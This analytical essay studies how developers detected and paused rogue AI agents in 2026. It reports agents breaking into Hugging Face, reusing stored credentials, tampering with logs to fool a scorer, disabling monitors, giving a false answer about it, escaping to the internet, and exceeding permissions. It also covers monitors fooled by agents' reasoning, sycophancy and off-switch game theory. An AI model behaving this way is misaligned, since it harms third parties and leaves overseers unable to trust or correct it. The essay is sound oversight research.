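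Stopping a run also doesn't remove what its agents left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had stored and used them to regain administrator access to the software service.

### Was the delay in noticing or in deciding?

How quickly OpenAI noticed and decided depends on who has to notice. If any employee seeing the problem counts, OpenAI took 14 days to notice and 54 to decide. If the sign has to reach people who recognise it and can act, OpenAI took 68 days to notice and less than six hours to decide.

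The second count reflects better on the people who finally stopped the runs, but it doesn't show where the time went. Better detectors could have shortened the first 14 days. During the other 54, people inside the company knew at least some of the facts. The agents got into Hugging Face 60 days after their first note. If that intrusion counts as the irreversible harm, OpenAI acted eight days too late, although its internal team had first seen the behaviour 46 days before the intrusion.

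An earlier decision may also have caused some of the delay in noticing. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times investigation, describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the attack. They worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and according to the employees, nothing changed. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. If the employees' account is right, the release schedule affected how soon anyone would notice a flaw, before there was a particular flaw to weigh against the schedule.

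### How much can agents do while people decide?

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to the timeline quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. That is an average of one action every 22 seconds for four and a half days. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. A person who spent ten seconds on each action would need 49 hours to read the whole log.

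At the average rate, the agents would take about 900 actions in the five and a half hours between OpenAI's last alert and its first stops. OpenAI now gives its teams 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they must pause, and the agents would still take about 80 actions in that time.

The number of actions makes the damage look greater than it was. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, and that the agents made every destructive request to Hugging Face's cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result. But the failures make the attack harder to follow, because defenders have to find the few steps that succeeded among thousands that failed.

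Hugging Face used a language model to sort through its security data, which helped to flag the break-in. AI agents then analysed the log in hours, a job that would usually have taken days. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. Weekends were also a difficulty for OpenAI, where the alert of 27 June, the crash of 4 July and the alert of 19 July all fell on a Saturday or Sunday.

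AI monitors can be fooled, though. METR used models similar to those in the attack to help it read the agents' records, and its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, found that the agents' own reasoning often swayed these models. He called the analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Such a monitor would speed up the reading but miss an agent that justified its actions convincingly.

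### Did other developers notice sooner?

Other developers had similar cases. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta admitted within weeks that their models had hacked real systems during tests. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Google also disclosed a case from a test in May. DT Next reports that all these attacks happened without the developers' knowledge, and that OpenAI's systems also hacked or tried to hack other organisations, including US government agencies. In one such case, OpenAI's systems accessed a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, on 18 June, and OpenAI learned of it only in August.

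The table sets these cases beside the July attack and two smaller incidents at OpenAI in October. A dash marks a missing date.

| Case | First action | Developer noticed | Stop or disclosure | Time to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Disclosed 30 July | Up to four months |
| Google, test | May | Not at the time | – | – |
| OpenAI, agents' message board | 12 May | About 26 May, by one team | First runs stopped 19 July | 14 days |
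| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | August | – | 6 to 10 weeks |
| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | First runs stopped 19 July, disclosed 21 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI, two coding agents | 3 and 6 October | Same day | Disclosed 20 October | Less than a day |

The intervals are not strictly comparable. Anthropic may have known for some time before it published, so four months is an upper limit. The table also omits incidents nobody has found yet, which makes developers look quicker than they are. Still, every measurable interval before October is at least nine days, and delays that long are hard to blame on one careless team.

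### Did the agents resist being stopped?

Nothing in OpenAI's report shows the agents resisting a shutdown, but they did use deception. METR and Redwood Research told Forlini that the agents ran a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions. The agents were trying to convince the automated scorer that they had solved the test properly. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to mislead human reviewers, and none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its monitors read.

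The incident is a reasonable test of what overseers do when the AI isn't resisting them, and most of the delay came before anyone decided to stop the agents. It is weaker evidence that the agents were corrigible, since nobody checked how they would behave with advance notice of a stop. They also kept looking for new routes after the security team closed the old ones in July. If the agents had tried to avoid a shutdown, the hours between the alert and the first stops could have mattered far more, because by then they had the security tool's credentials.

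### Would people notice sooner outside a test?

OpenAI's main reply is that these were tests, with weaker safeguards than its products have. It had switched some off to measure what the models could do. In later experiments, models running with the instructions and software used in its products were more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task. A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run that OpenAI rechecked.

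This is a good reason not to apply the 68 days to a chatbot or coding tool that customers use. But OpenAI calls some of the experiments preliminary, and it ran them on an attack it already understood. A new model also spends its first months in training and testing, when the developer has the least experience with it. If a dangerous flaw appears before release, catching it depends on the company's internal monitoring.

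That monitoring seems to have improved by October. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) describes two of OpenAI's internal coding agents that disabled parts of the system monitoring them. One was told not to send messages and applied this to the monitor's alerts, so they stopped reaching the researcher. The other removed the monitoring while moving some code and gave a false answer when asked about it. OpenAI noticed both on the same day. It has not concluded that either agent meant to escape supervision, and it rated neither case serious enough to trigger an automatic stop.

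## Have competing developers paused when pausing cost them?

OpenAI lost little by halting the July test runs, because they were only tests and had already gone wrong. Pausing training is harder when a company hopes to sell the model and its competitors are still training theirs. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training under these conditions in 2026. Their pauses lasted days or weeks and covered only part of their work, and each company decided for itself when to resume.

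The table lists the stops that became public in 2026, counting delayed releases as stops. RL is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards whatever scored well. Pretraining is the earlier stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. A dash marks missing information.

| Developer and start | Trigger | What stopped | What went on | Length | What ended it |
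|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Mythos model's hacking skill | Release of Mythos | Releases of other models | About four months | Anthropic's decision |
| Anthropic, June | US government order | Foreign nationals' access to its two newest models | – | – | – |
| OpenAI, 20 July | Agents' break-in to its research systems | Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Work that met new controls | Varied, with some work still paused on 18 August | Stronger isolation |
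| Anthropic, by August | Came after its models breached three organisations | External cyber tests and higher-risk RL | Lower-risk training | Several weeks for the RL | – |
| OpenAI, 7 August | Signs of extreme hacking skill in its Astra model | Astra work without new controls | Astra work with them | Release began 3 September | New controls |
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face attack and the signs from Astra | RL on models meant for release | Other research and products | Two weeks | Stronger defences and monitoring |
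| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face attack and the signs from Astra | Its largest planned RL run | Smaller runs | Until 28 August | OpenAI's decision |
| Meta, by September | Safety and security concerns | Launch of a Muse model | – | – | – |
| OpenAI, 20 September | An agent's escape to the internet | Training and testing of its best models | Work on weaker models | 11 days | Repairs after a test of its defences |
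| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its permissions in tests | Its October release | Sale of earlier models | OpenAI still cited it as held back on 18 November | – |
| Anthropic, November | Higher safety standard, no incident | Pretraining of its next model | Sales, releases and safety research | At least six weeks | Anthropic will decide |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Weak detection of misuse | General release of new frontier models | Sale of current models | Open | Better detection |

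The table leaves out the times when people could have stopped but didn't, such as 27 June, when OpenAI's on-call staff advised against ending a run. Companies probably announce pauses more readily than decisions to continue, so the table makes them look more willing to stop than they are.

### What did OpenAI's training pauses cover?

On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had broken into its research systems, and it shut down a service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI also stopped its most capable models from working in any research run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each remaining job before letting it resume.

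In August, OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, as it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company used the time to attack and strengthen its research systems and to extend its monitoring. It held back its largest planned RL run for longer while it tested smaller ones, and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Other research and product work continued, Fortune (2026) reported.

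OpenAI said it slowed down in August because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber danger in the company's own safety rules. Fortune reports that OpenAI did not consider the pause a direct reaction to Hugging Face, but in September OpenAI cited the pause as an example of acting on its safety commitments after that incident.

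The September pause was broader. An agent in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post when it reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network restrictions. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI's monitor detected this after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run still continued for about two and a half hours. Detection was much faster than in May, when OpenAI took 14 days to notice its agents' message board, and most of the remaining delay was in stopping the run.

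When OpenAI looked further, it found other cases. Its monitor had rated some of them too low in severity, and reviewers had misread some alerts. When an agent did not get the information it was looking for, reviewers sometimes took this as a sign that it had not got out, even though it had contacted outside services.

Reports disagree about when the escape happened. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates it to 2 September, but OpenAI's statement of 23 October, which ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes in full, gives 20 September. The Tribune also quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That fits 20 September, so NDTV's date is probably a misprint.

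### Who decided that training could resume?

OpenAI did pause training. Before resuming, it cut most of its research systems' connections to the internet, keeping a few for jobs such as logging, and then told teams of its own agents to try to break out. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of the services that still had a connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI made repairs, tightened the restrictions and resumed training without live internet access. Three weeks later, it described the work publicly in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

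Three days before the restart, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any RL run on their most capable models. OpenAI was still developing the framework for these documents. The company's decisions may go to an internal advisory group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee them, but no outsider had to approve the restart.

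Outsiders have found problems that OpenAI missed. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the two groups had not verified the fixes.

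Most of this work repaired the systems around the models rather than the models. OpenAI did take a step towards a full round of correction in September, when it said it would not resume training the model that had escaped and would start a new run with extra alignment measures. It had also locked away the research prototype involved in the July attack, but it had never meant to release that model (OpenAI, 2026). A new run can still reproduce the old flaw, and 11 days is little time to tell whether the training has changed enough to prevent that.

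### Which models did developers keep from the public?

Delaying a release costs a company sales but doesn't have to slow its research. The company can keep training the model and using it internally, so a delay doesn't protect anyone from what the model might do there.

Anthropic's delay of Mythos was the longest. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, describes how the model had found more than ten thousand security flaws in networks that people thought were highly secure. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post about Anthropic's pauses).

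Astra's delay was shorter. On 7 August, OpenAI said it would slow the model's development until it had the safeguards its own safety rules required. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. OpenAI began a limited release on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement, according to its *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) points out that the original release date was not public, so it is unclear how much time OpenAI lost.

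GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer holding back a model because of the model's own behaviour. OpenAI shelved the model's planned October release after it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Better isolation of the training system would not fix this kind of flaw. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited Astra as an example of a model that the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

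Meta's delay is harder to assess. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentioned it in September while implying that the industry did not need a general slowdown (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026). Companies often release products late, and an outsider couldn't distinguish this delay from an ordinary one without knowing what Meta's tests found.

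Claude Fable 5 was suspended in June because the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The department cited national security concerns but did not define them, and Anthropic disputed the order. The suspension shows that a government can halt some uses of a model quickly, but it is no evidence that Anthropic was willing to pause.

### Why did Anthropic delay its next model?

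When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had also halted external cyber evaluations and paused training in its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

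Anthropic made a larger change in the autumn. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said the delay was not a response to an incident or to a credible concern that one had occurred. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

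Anthropic's pretraining delay is the only training pause in the table that, according to its developer, did not follow an incident or a warning about a particular model. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, and that it put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it could better detect misuse.

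Anthropic kept selling its existing models, though. It had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the hold on new releases became public.

### How much ground did the pauses give up?

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both say slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. According to Business Standard, OpenAI said this specifically about its September pause. In August, it had already written that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Neither company has published an estimate of the loss, but the speed of the race puts an upper limit on it.

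If the length of task that rivals' models can do doubles every four months, it grows by about 6% during an 11-day pause, 8% in two weeks and 27% in six weeks. A developer would fall this far behind only if it made no progress during the pause, and none of them stopped completely. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week pause would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, while an 11-day pause would use up about an eighth.

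The six weeks look smaller when compared with Anthropic's recent progress. METR staff worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October and concluded that its AI was improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double speed, Anthropic would make as much progress in half a year as it used to make in a year. If it made no progress for six of those 26 weeks, it would still make about nine months' worth at the old rate.

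In a fast takeoff where the length of tasks AIs can complete doubles every month, rivals' task length would grow by 28% during an 11-day pause, about as much as it now grows in six weeks. The 2026 record therefore shows only that developers will accept pauses of this length when rivals are improving at today's pace.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to run. A company that continues this monitoring after a pause ends loses some speed every day, which may matter more over a year than a single two-week stop.

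### Did competitors slow down too?

Amodei called for the industry to slow down on 12 September. Over the next ten weeks, Anthropic and Google released at least seven frontier models between them:

- Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.
- Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, ending with Gemini 4 Neon.
- Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

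Anthropic's first release after its chief executive called for a slowdown came ten days later. The release does not strictly contradict the call, because a company can sell a finished model while delaying the next one, and a model released in September may have finished most of its training months earlier. But customers and rivals saw better models arrive without a break.

Google's releases are the best evidence that Anthropic's delay could put it at a disadvantage. Just as Anthropic was putting off training its next model, Google said its newest Gemini 4 model ranked first on an index of coding agents. The dates come from Freedom Bunker, a weak source that reposts other people's articles, but they fit the wider pattern.

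### Restraint, repair or publicity?

A pause shows restraint only if the company would have been better off carrying on. OpenAI's July stop does not meet this condition, because its agents had attacked another company and could have done it again. The repairs were in OpenAI's own interest, even if it cared nothing about a future AI takeover. By 6 August, OpenAI was already "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

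The need for repairs explains most of what OpenAI did in August and September too. It stopped jobs that its systems could not contain, strengthened the systems, and then resumed the jobs. By October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Another escape could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, so even a company acting only in its own interest might have paused.

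The developer held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of a problem in the model's behaviour, not to repair its own systems. A selfish company might still have delayed the model, since customers would not want an agent that exceeds its permissions. The delay is therefore good evidence that a developer will hold back a product that would embarrass it, but weaker evidence that it will hold back one that customers would like and only its safety researchers distrust.

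Anthropic's delay is the best example of restraint. The company says that nothing had gone wrong, it moved staff away from its main commercial work, and at least one competitor kept releasing models. But Anthropic was also protecting itself, because the weights are among its most valuable property and it would have good reason to guard them better against theft even if the model were perfectly safe. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this really hurts it in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances that outsiders can't easily see.

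Tech Trenches argues that the announcement was publicity. On 26 October, Anthropic disclosed the delay as a risk to investors in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Its shares began trading on 19 November, and Amodei published his essay 11 days later. Tech Trenches says the company presented the delay as a business risk before the listing and as leadership on safety afterwards.

The early disclosure also counts against the idea that Anthropic invented the delay. Because a company risks legal action if it makes a false statement in a prospectus, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the essay came out, but funds that track a stock index had to buy them that day, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

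Warnings about AI don't obviously please investors either. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a report in The Information that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to talk less about doom, though another investor found the company's warnings credible. Publicity could help Anthropic in other ways, such as by winning support for rules that large companies can afford more easily than small ones. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, makes this complaint about the law Amodei wants.

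A desire for publicity explains when and how the companies described their pauses better than why they paused. OpenAI seems to have paused training mainly to make repairs it needed anyway. Anthropic probably delayed out of both restraint and self-protection, but the public evidence isn't enough to tell how much each mattered.

### What evidence would separate these explanations?

Anthropic is outsiders' only source for the planned November start of pretraining, and they will also depend on it to learn when pretraining starts. They could not tell a delay for safety from one caused by late chips or a slow engineering fix. Dated plans and messages from before the decision would show whether safety was the reason. Records of how the company used its chips during the delay would also help, since the delay would set it back less if it moved them to another project that makes models more capable.

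Independent evaluators could check these records. METR staff were probably inside Anthropic when it decided to delay, since their visit ended three days after the prospectus said the company had "recently" done so. But according to Mowshowitz, evaluators don't yet get the same access as employees, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

What Anthropic does in January will be another test. It would be strong evidence of restraint if Anthropic wrote down how well aligned its models must be before pretraining can start, failed to meet that standard, and kept waiting while Google released something better. If it starts as soon as the weights are secure, with little improvement in alignment, the delay will look more like a security repair. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei expects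 the company to notice in time and then act.

A longer pause would be even more informative. The training pauses of 2026 were mostly shorter than the few months that usually separate the leading companies, so a developer could finish one and still be near the front. No developer is known to have continued a repair after a rival overtook it.

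## Why do organisations carry on after a warning?

OpenAI kept its agents running after earlier warnings, including the alert of 27 June, and stopped them only in July 2026. People can make such a choice without being reckless. They carry on if they would lose more by stopping than they themselves expect to lose by continuing.

Let p be the probability that a warning is real, H the total harm if it is real and the work continues, s the share of that harm that falls on the overseers, and c what a stop would cost them. If a stop would prevent the harm, they stop when

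p × s × H > c.

Suppose carrying on could cause a harm of 1,000, and stopping would lose the overseers 20. If they bore all of the harm, they would stop once its probability passed 2%. If they bear only a tenth of it, they wait until the probability passes 20%. Between 2% and 20%, they carry on even though stopping would lower the total expected loss across everyone affected.

### What makes overseers wait?

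Organisations may carry on after a warning because outsiders often bear most of the harm. In July, OpenAI's agents ran their code on Hugging Face's servers, and Hugging Face had to clean up. Lawsuits, lost customers and regulation can make the developer bear some of the harm, but they usually come later and only if someone traces the damage. A developer with a rival has more to lose by stopping, because it also falls behind.

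False alarms lower p. Suppose one run in 100 has a serious flaw, and a monitor raises an alert in 90% of the flawed runs and 5% of the harmless ones. Then only about 15% of its alerts are real. The overseers who wait for a 20% probability would ignore every alert, including the roughly one in seven that are real. A second, independent alert would raise the probability to 77%. But two alerts from the same monitor are rarely independent, since whatever caused the first false alarm will probably cause another.

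Ambiguous evidence also makes wishful thinking easier. If the signs fit any probability from 5% to 40%, a manager with a launch date can honestly settle on 10%. The delay from stopping is easier to see than the risk of continuing, because the schedule slips that same day.

An organisation can also be slow to stop when its managers share the loss from carrying on. Suppose ten managers would share a loss of 100 equally, but whoever orders the stop bears a loss of 3 alone, in standing with colleagues. A manager who faced the whole loss would order the stop once the probability of the loss passed 3%. Each of the ten would lose only 10, so each waits until the probability passes 30% or one of the others acts.

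### What is an off switch worth if its holder won't use it?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an AI would leave its own off switch working. The AI in the game aims to do what its human wants but is unsure what that is. It can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off. Switching off is worth 0.

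An AI might have a plan that is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If it first waits for a human who can tell whether the plan is good or bad, she allows the good plan and stops the bad one, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The gain of 6 gives the AI a reason to keep its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that any such AI has a reason to keep the switch if the human is rational and the AI thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

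In their game, the human loses nothing by pressing the switch. Suppose she loses k instead. When the plan is bad, she loses k if she stops it and 30 if she doesn't, so she stops it only if k is below 30. The expected value is then 8 − 0.2k, which falls from 8 to 2 as k rises from 0 to 30. Above 30, she never presses the switch, and the value stays at 2, the same as if the AI had no switch. If outsiders bear 20 of the 30, the bad plan takes only 10 from her, so she no longer presses the switch once k passes 10.

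She also has to know which plan is bad. In the next table, she has a warning instead of certainty, and the table shows the most she would give up to act on it. The warning rates are invented.

| Warning | How often it appears if the plan is bad | How often it appears if the plan is good | Chance that the plan is bad, given a warning | Highest cost at which stopping pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 100% | 30 |
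| Good | 90% | 5% | 82% | 22.7 |
| Vague | 60% | 30% | 33% | 3.3 |

A vague warning raises the probability that the plan is bad from 20% to 33%, but the human would accept a loss of only 3.3 to stop it. Moderate doubt about the evidence can therefore discourage the human from stopping the plan as much as a large loss from stopping would.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also asked what happens when the human makes mistakes. They write that an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not show the child a big red off switch. In the example above, if the human decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 1, less than the 2 the AI gets by acting at once, so an AI that wanted to help her would bypass the switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that the AI's uncertainty about what its human wants must therefore be balanced. With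 too little uncertainty, the AI has little reason to defer to an irrational human, and with too much, it asks so often that it is of little use.

If the human never presses the switch, waiting for her is worth 2, the same as acting at once, so the AI has no reason to evade her or to consult her. In this model, her reluctance removes the benefit of corrigibility without making the AI less corrigible.

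*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the model to a human who must decide whether to pay attention. At each step, the AI chooses whether to act or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee it. A correction is possible only if the AI asks while the human is overseeing. In one simulation, an AI had learned a route across a grid before the researchers put lava in its way. The human player could only choose at random among moves that avoided the lava. Even so, the AI learned to ask near the lava and the human player learned to oversee it there, and the AI reached its goal without touching the lava.

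This worked because the penalty for touching lava counted for both players. Overman and Bayati show that a designer can make safe behaviour worthwhile by setting that penalty high enough. Inside a company, nobody sets such a penalty, and managers feel only the part of the harm that affects them.

### Why did NASA launch Challenger?

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The evening before, engineers had advised against the launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, took testimony from nearly everyone involved, so the record shows how the decision changed over a few hours.

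The danger came from the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. In December 1982, NASA classed them as parts that had no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after a flight returned with signs that a main seal had failed, NASA put a formal constraint on later launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall centre, waived it six times in a row. Neither the head of space flight nor the manager of the shuttle programme knew about the constraint or the waivers when they reviewed Challenger's flight.

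On 27 January, the forecast for launch time was 26°F (−3°C). Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, feared that the rubber O-rings would seal too slowly in the cold. The coldest O-rings on any previous flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and that flight had let hot gas past a seal. In a conference call that evening, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F.

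NASA's managers disliked this. George Hardy, a deputy director at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. The Commission's investigators also asked about a remark by Mulloy that NASA would not be able to launch until April. The engineers' evidence was thin. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, could not quantify the risk when NASA asked. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had leaked far more, but he had been trying since October to get better data on the seals and still had none.

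Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision without asking the engineers, and Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching.

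Lund later testified that Thiokol was used to proving to NASA that its boosters were ready, but that evening it was trying to prove that they weren't. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. This reversal decided the outcome because the evidence was too weak to prove either case. With a 30% chance of seal failure, for instance, nobody could prove either that the seals were safe or that they would fail. NASA would have postponed the launch if it had applied its usual standard to the same data.

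The objection also never reached the programme's senior managers. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior at Marshall, testified that he chose not to pass it on. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that those managers would have launched if they had known all the facts. Forty years later, the OpenAI leaders who handled the July break-in were in a similar position, since they had not heard about the message board that others in the company had already found.

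### Did the managers take a risk they recognised?

The decision rule fits Challenger best if the managers saw the danger and judged a delay to be worse. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the case for years, rejects that account. She writes that the Commission's picture of production pressure, broken rules and a cover-up made the managers look like amoral calculators. She concluded that the accident "resulted from mistake, not misconduct".

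Diane Vaughan's book describes what she called the normalisation of deviance. Each time a shuttle came home with a damaged seal, the damage looked a little more like something the design could tolerate. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary on an American patient-safety site, describes the process as a culture in which people minimised or explained away test results they did not want. A second cause, according to the summary, was that separate parts of the organisation tended to keep their knowledge to themselves.

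The Presidential Commission found that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the joint as a problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. If every flight had carried a 12% chance of disaster, 24 successes in a row would still happen about one time in 20. All 24 earlier launches had also been in warmer weather.

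The remedy depends on whether Vaughan is right. If managers knowingly accept a danger because others will bear it, fines and lawsuits should change their decision by making them bear more of the harm. If they sincerely believe the danger is small, they will carry on despite a larger penalty, because they think they are very unlikely to incur it. Lund's testimony supports Vaughan, since he says he noticed only days later that the burden of proof had been reversed. Mulloy's remark about April suggests that the schedule mattered too. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, NASA pressured Thiokol's managers before they overruled their engineers. Such pressure can affect a decision even if nobody weighs lives against a launch date, because it influences which doubts people pursue.

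AI developers have plenty of odd results to get used to. On 27 June, the scanning may have passed for one more of them.

### Why did OpenAI release a model that felt wrong to its testers?

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually direct account of a company overruling a warning.

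One likely cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, because users tend to reward agreement. OpenAI thinks the new signal and several other changes, each of which looked good separately, together weakened the existing signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

Before OpenAI launched the update, the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were thinking more about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good test results, and it decided to launch the update.

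The newsletter Interconnects notes that strange models are common in AI development, that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with one, and that developers check something like hundreds of signals before a release. A tester's unease is then one vague warning among many reassuring numbers, which makes the choice to carry on easier to understand. In this case the numbers were misleading because they partly reflected users' approval, and a model that flatters its users will score well when they rate it.

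OpenAI acted quickly after the launch. It watched the model for two days, decided by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong, and changed the model's instructions late that night. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The evidence was clearer by then because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and their complaints came in on a scale that no tester could match. OpenAI was also embarrassed, and it could stop easily because the older version still worked.

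OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision and promised to block future releases over behaviour, even if the evidence is only impressions and the user trials look good. That moves the burden of proof back towards showing that a model is ready. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, which fits the promise, but that model had failed to stay within its permissions in tests, which is much firmer evidence than impressions.

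In August 2025, OpenAI found it harder to withdraw GPT-4o than to withdraw an update. It launched GPT-5 on 7 August and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Many users protested, some because they had built their work around the older model and some because they were attached to its personality. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. He later called the sudden removal a mistake.

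The episode shows that users can make it harder to stop a model. It doesn't show that OpenAI would give in to them if the model were a threat, because the company was replacing a product, not stopping a dangerous one. In April, users had known the new version for only a few days and could go back to a familiar one, whereas in August they were losing the familiar one. Sycophancy makes the problem worse, because customers may miss the trait that the developer wants to remove.

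### Would catching an AI trying to escape be enough?

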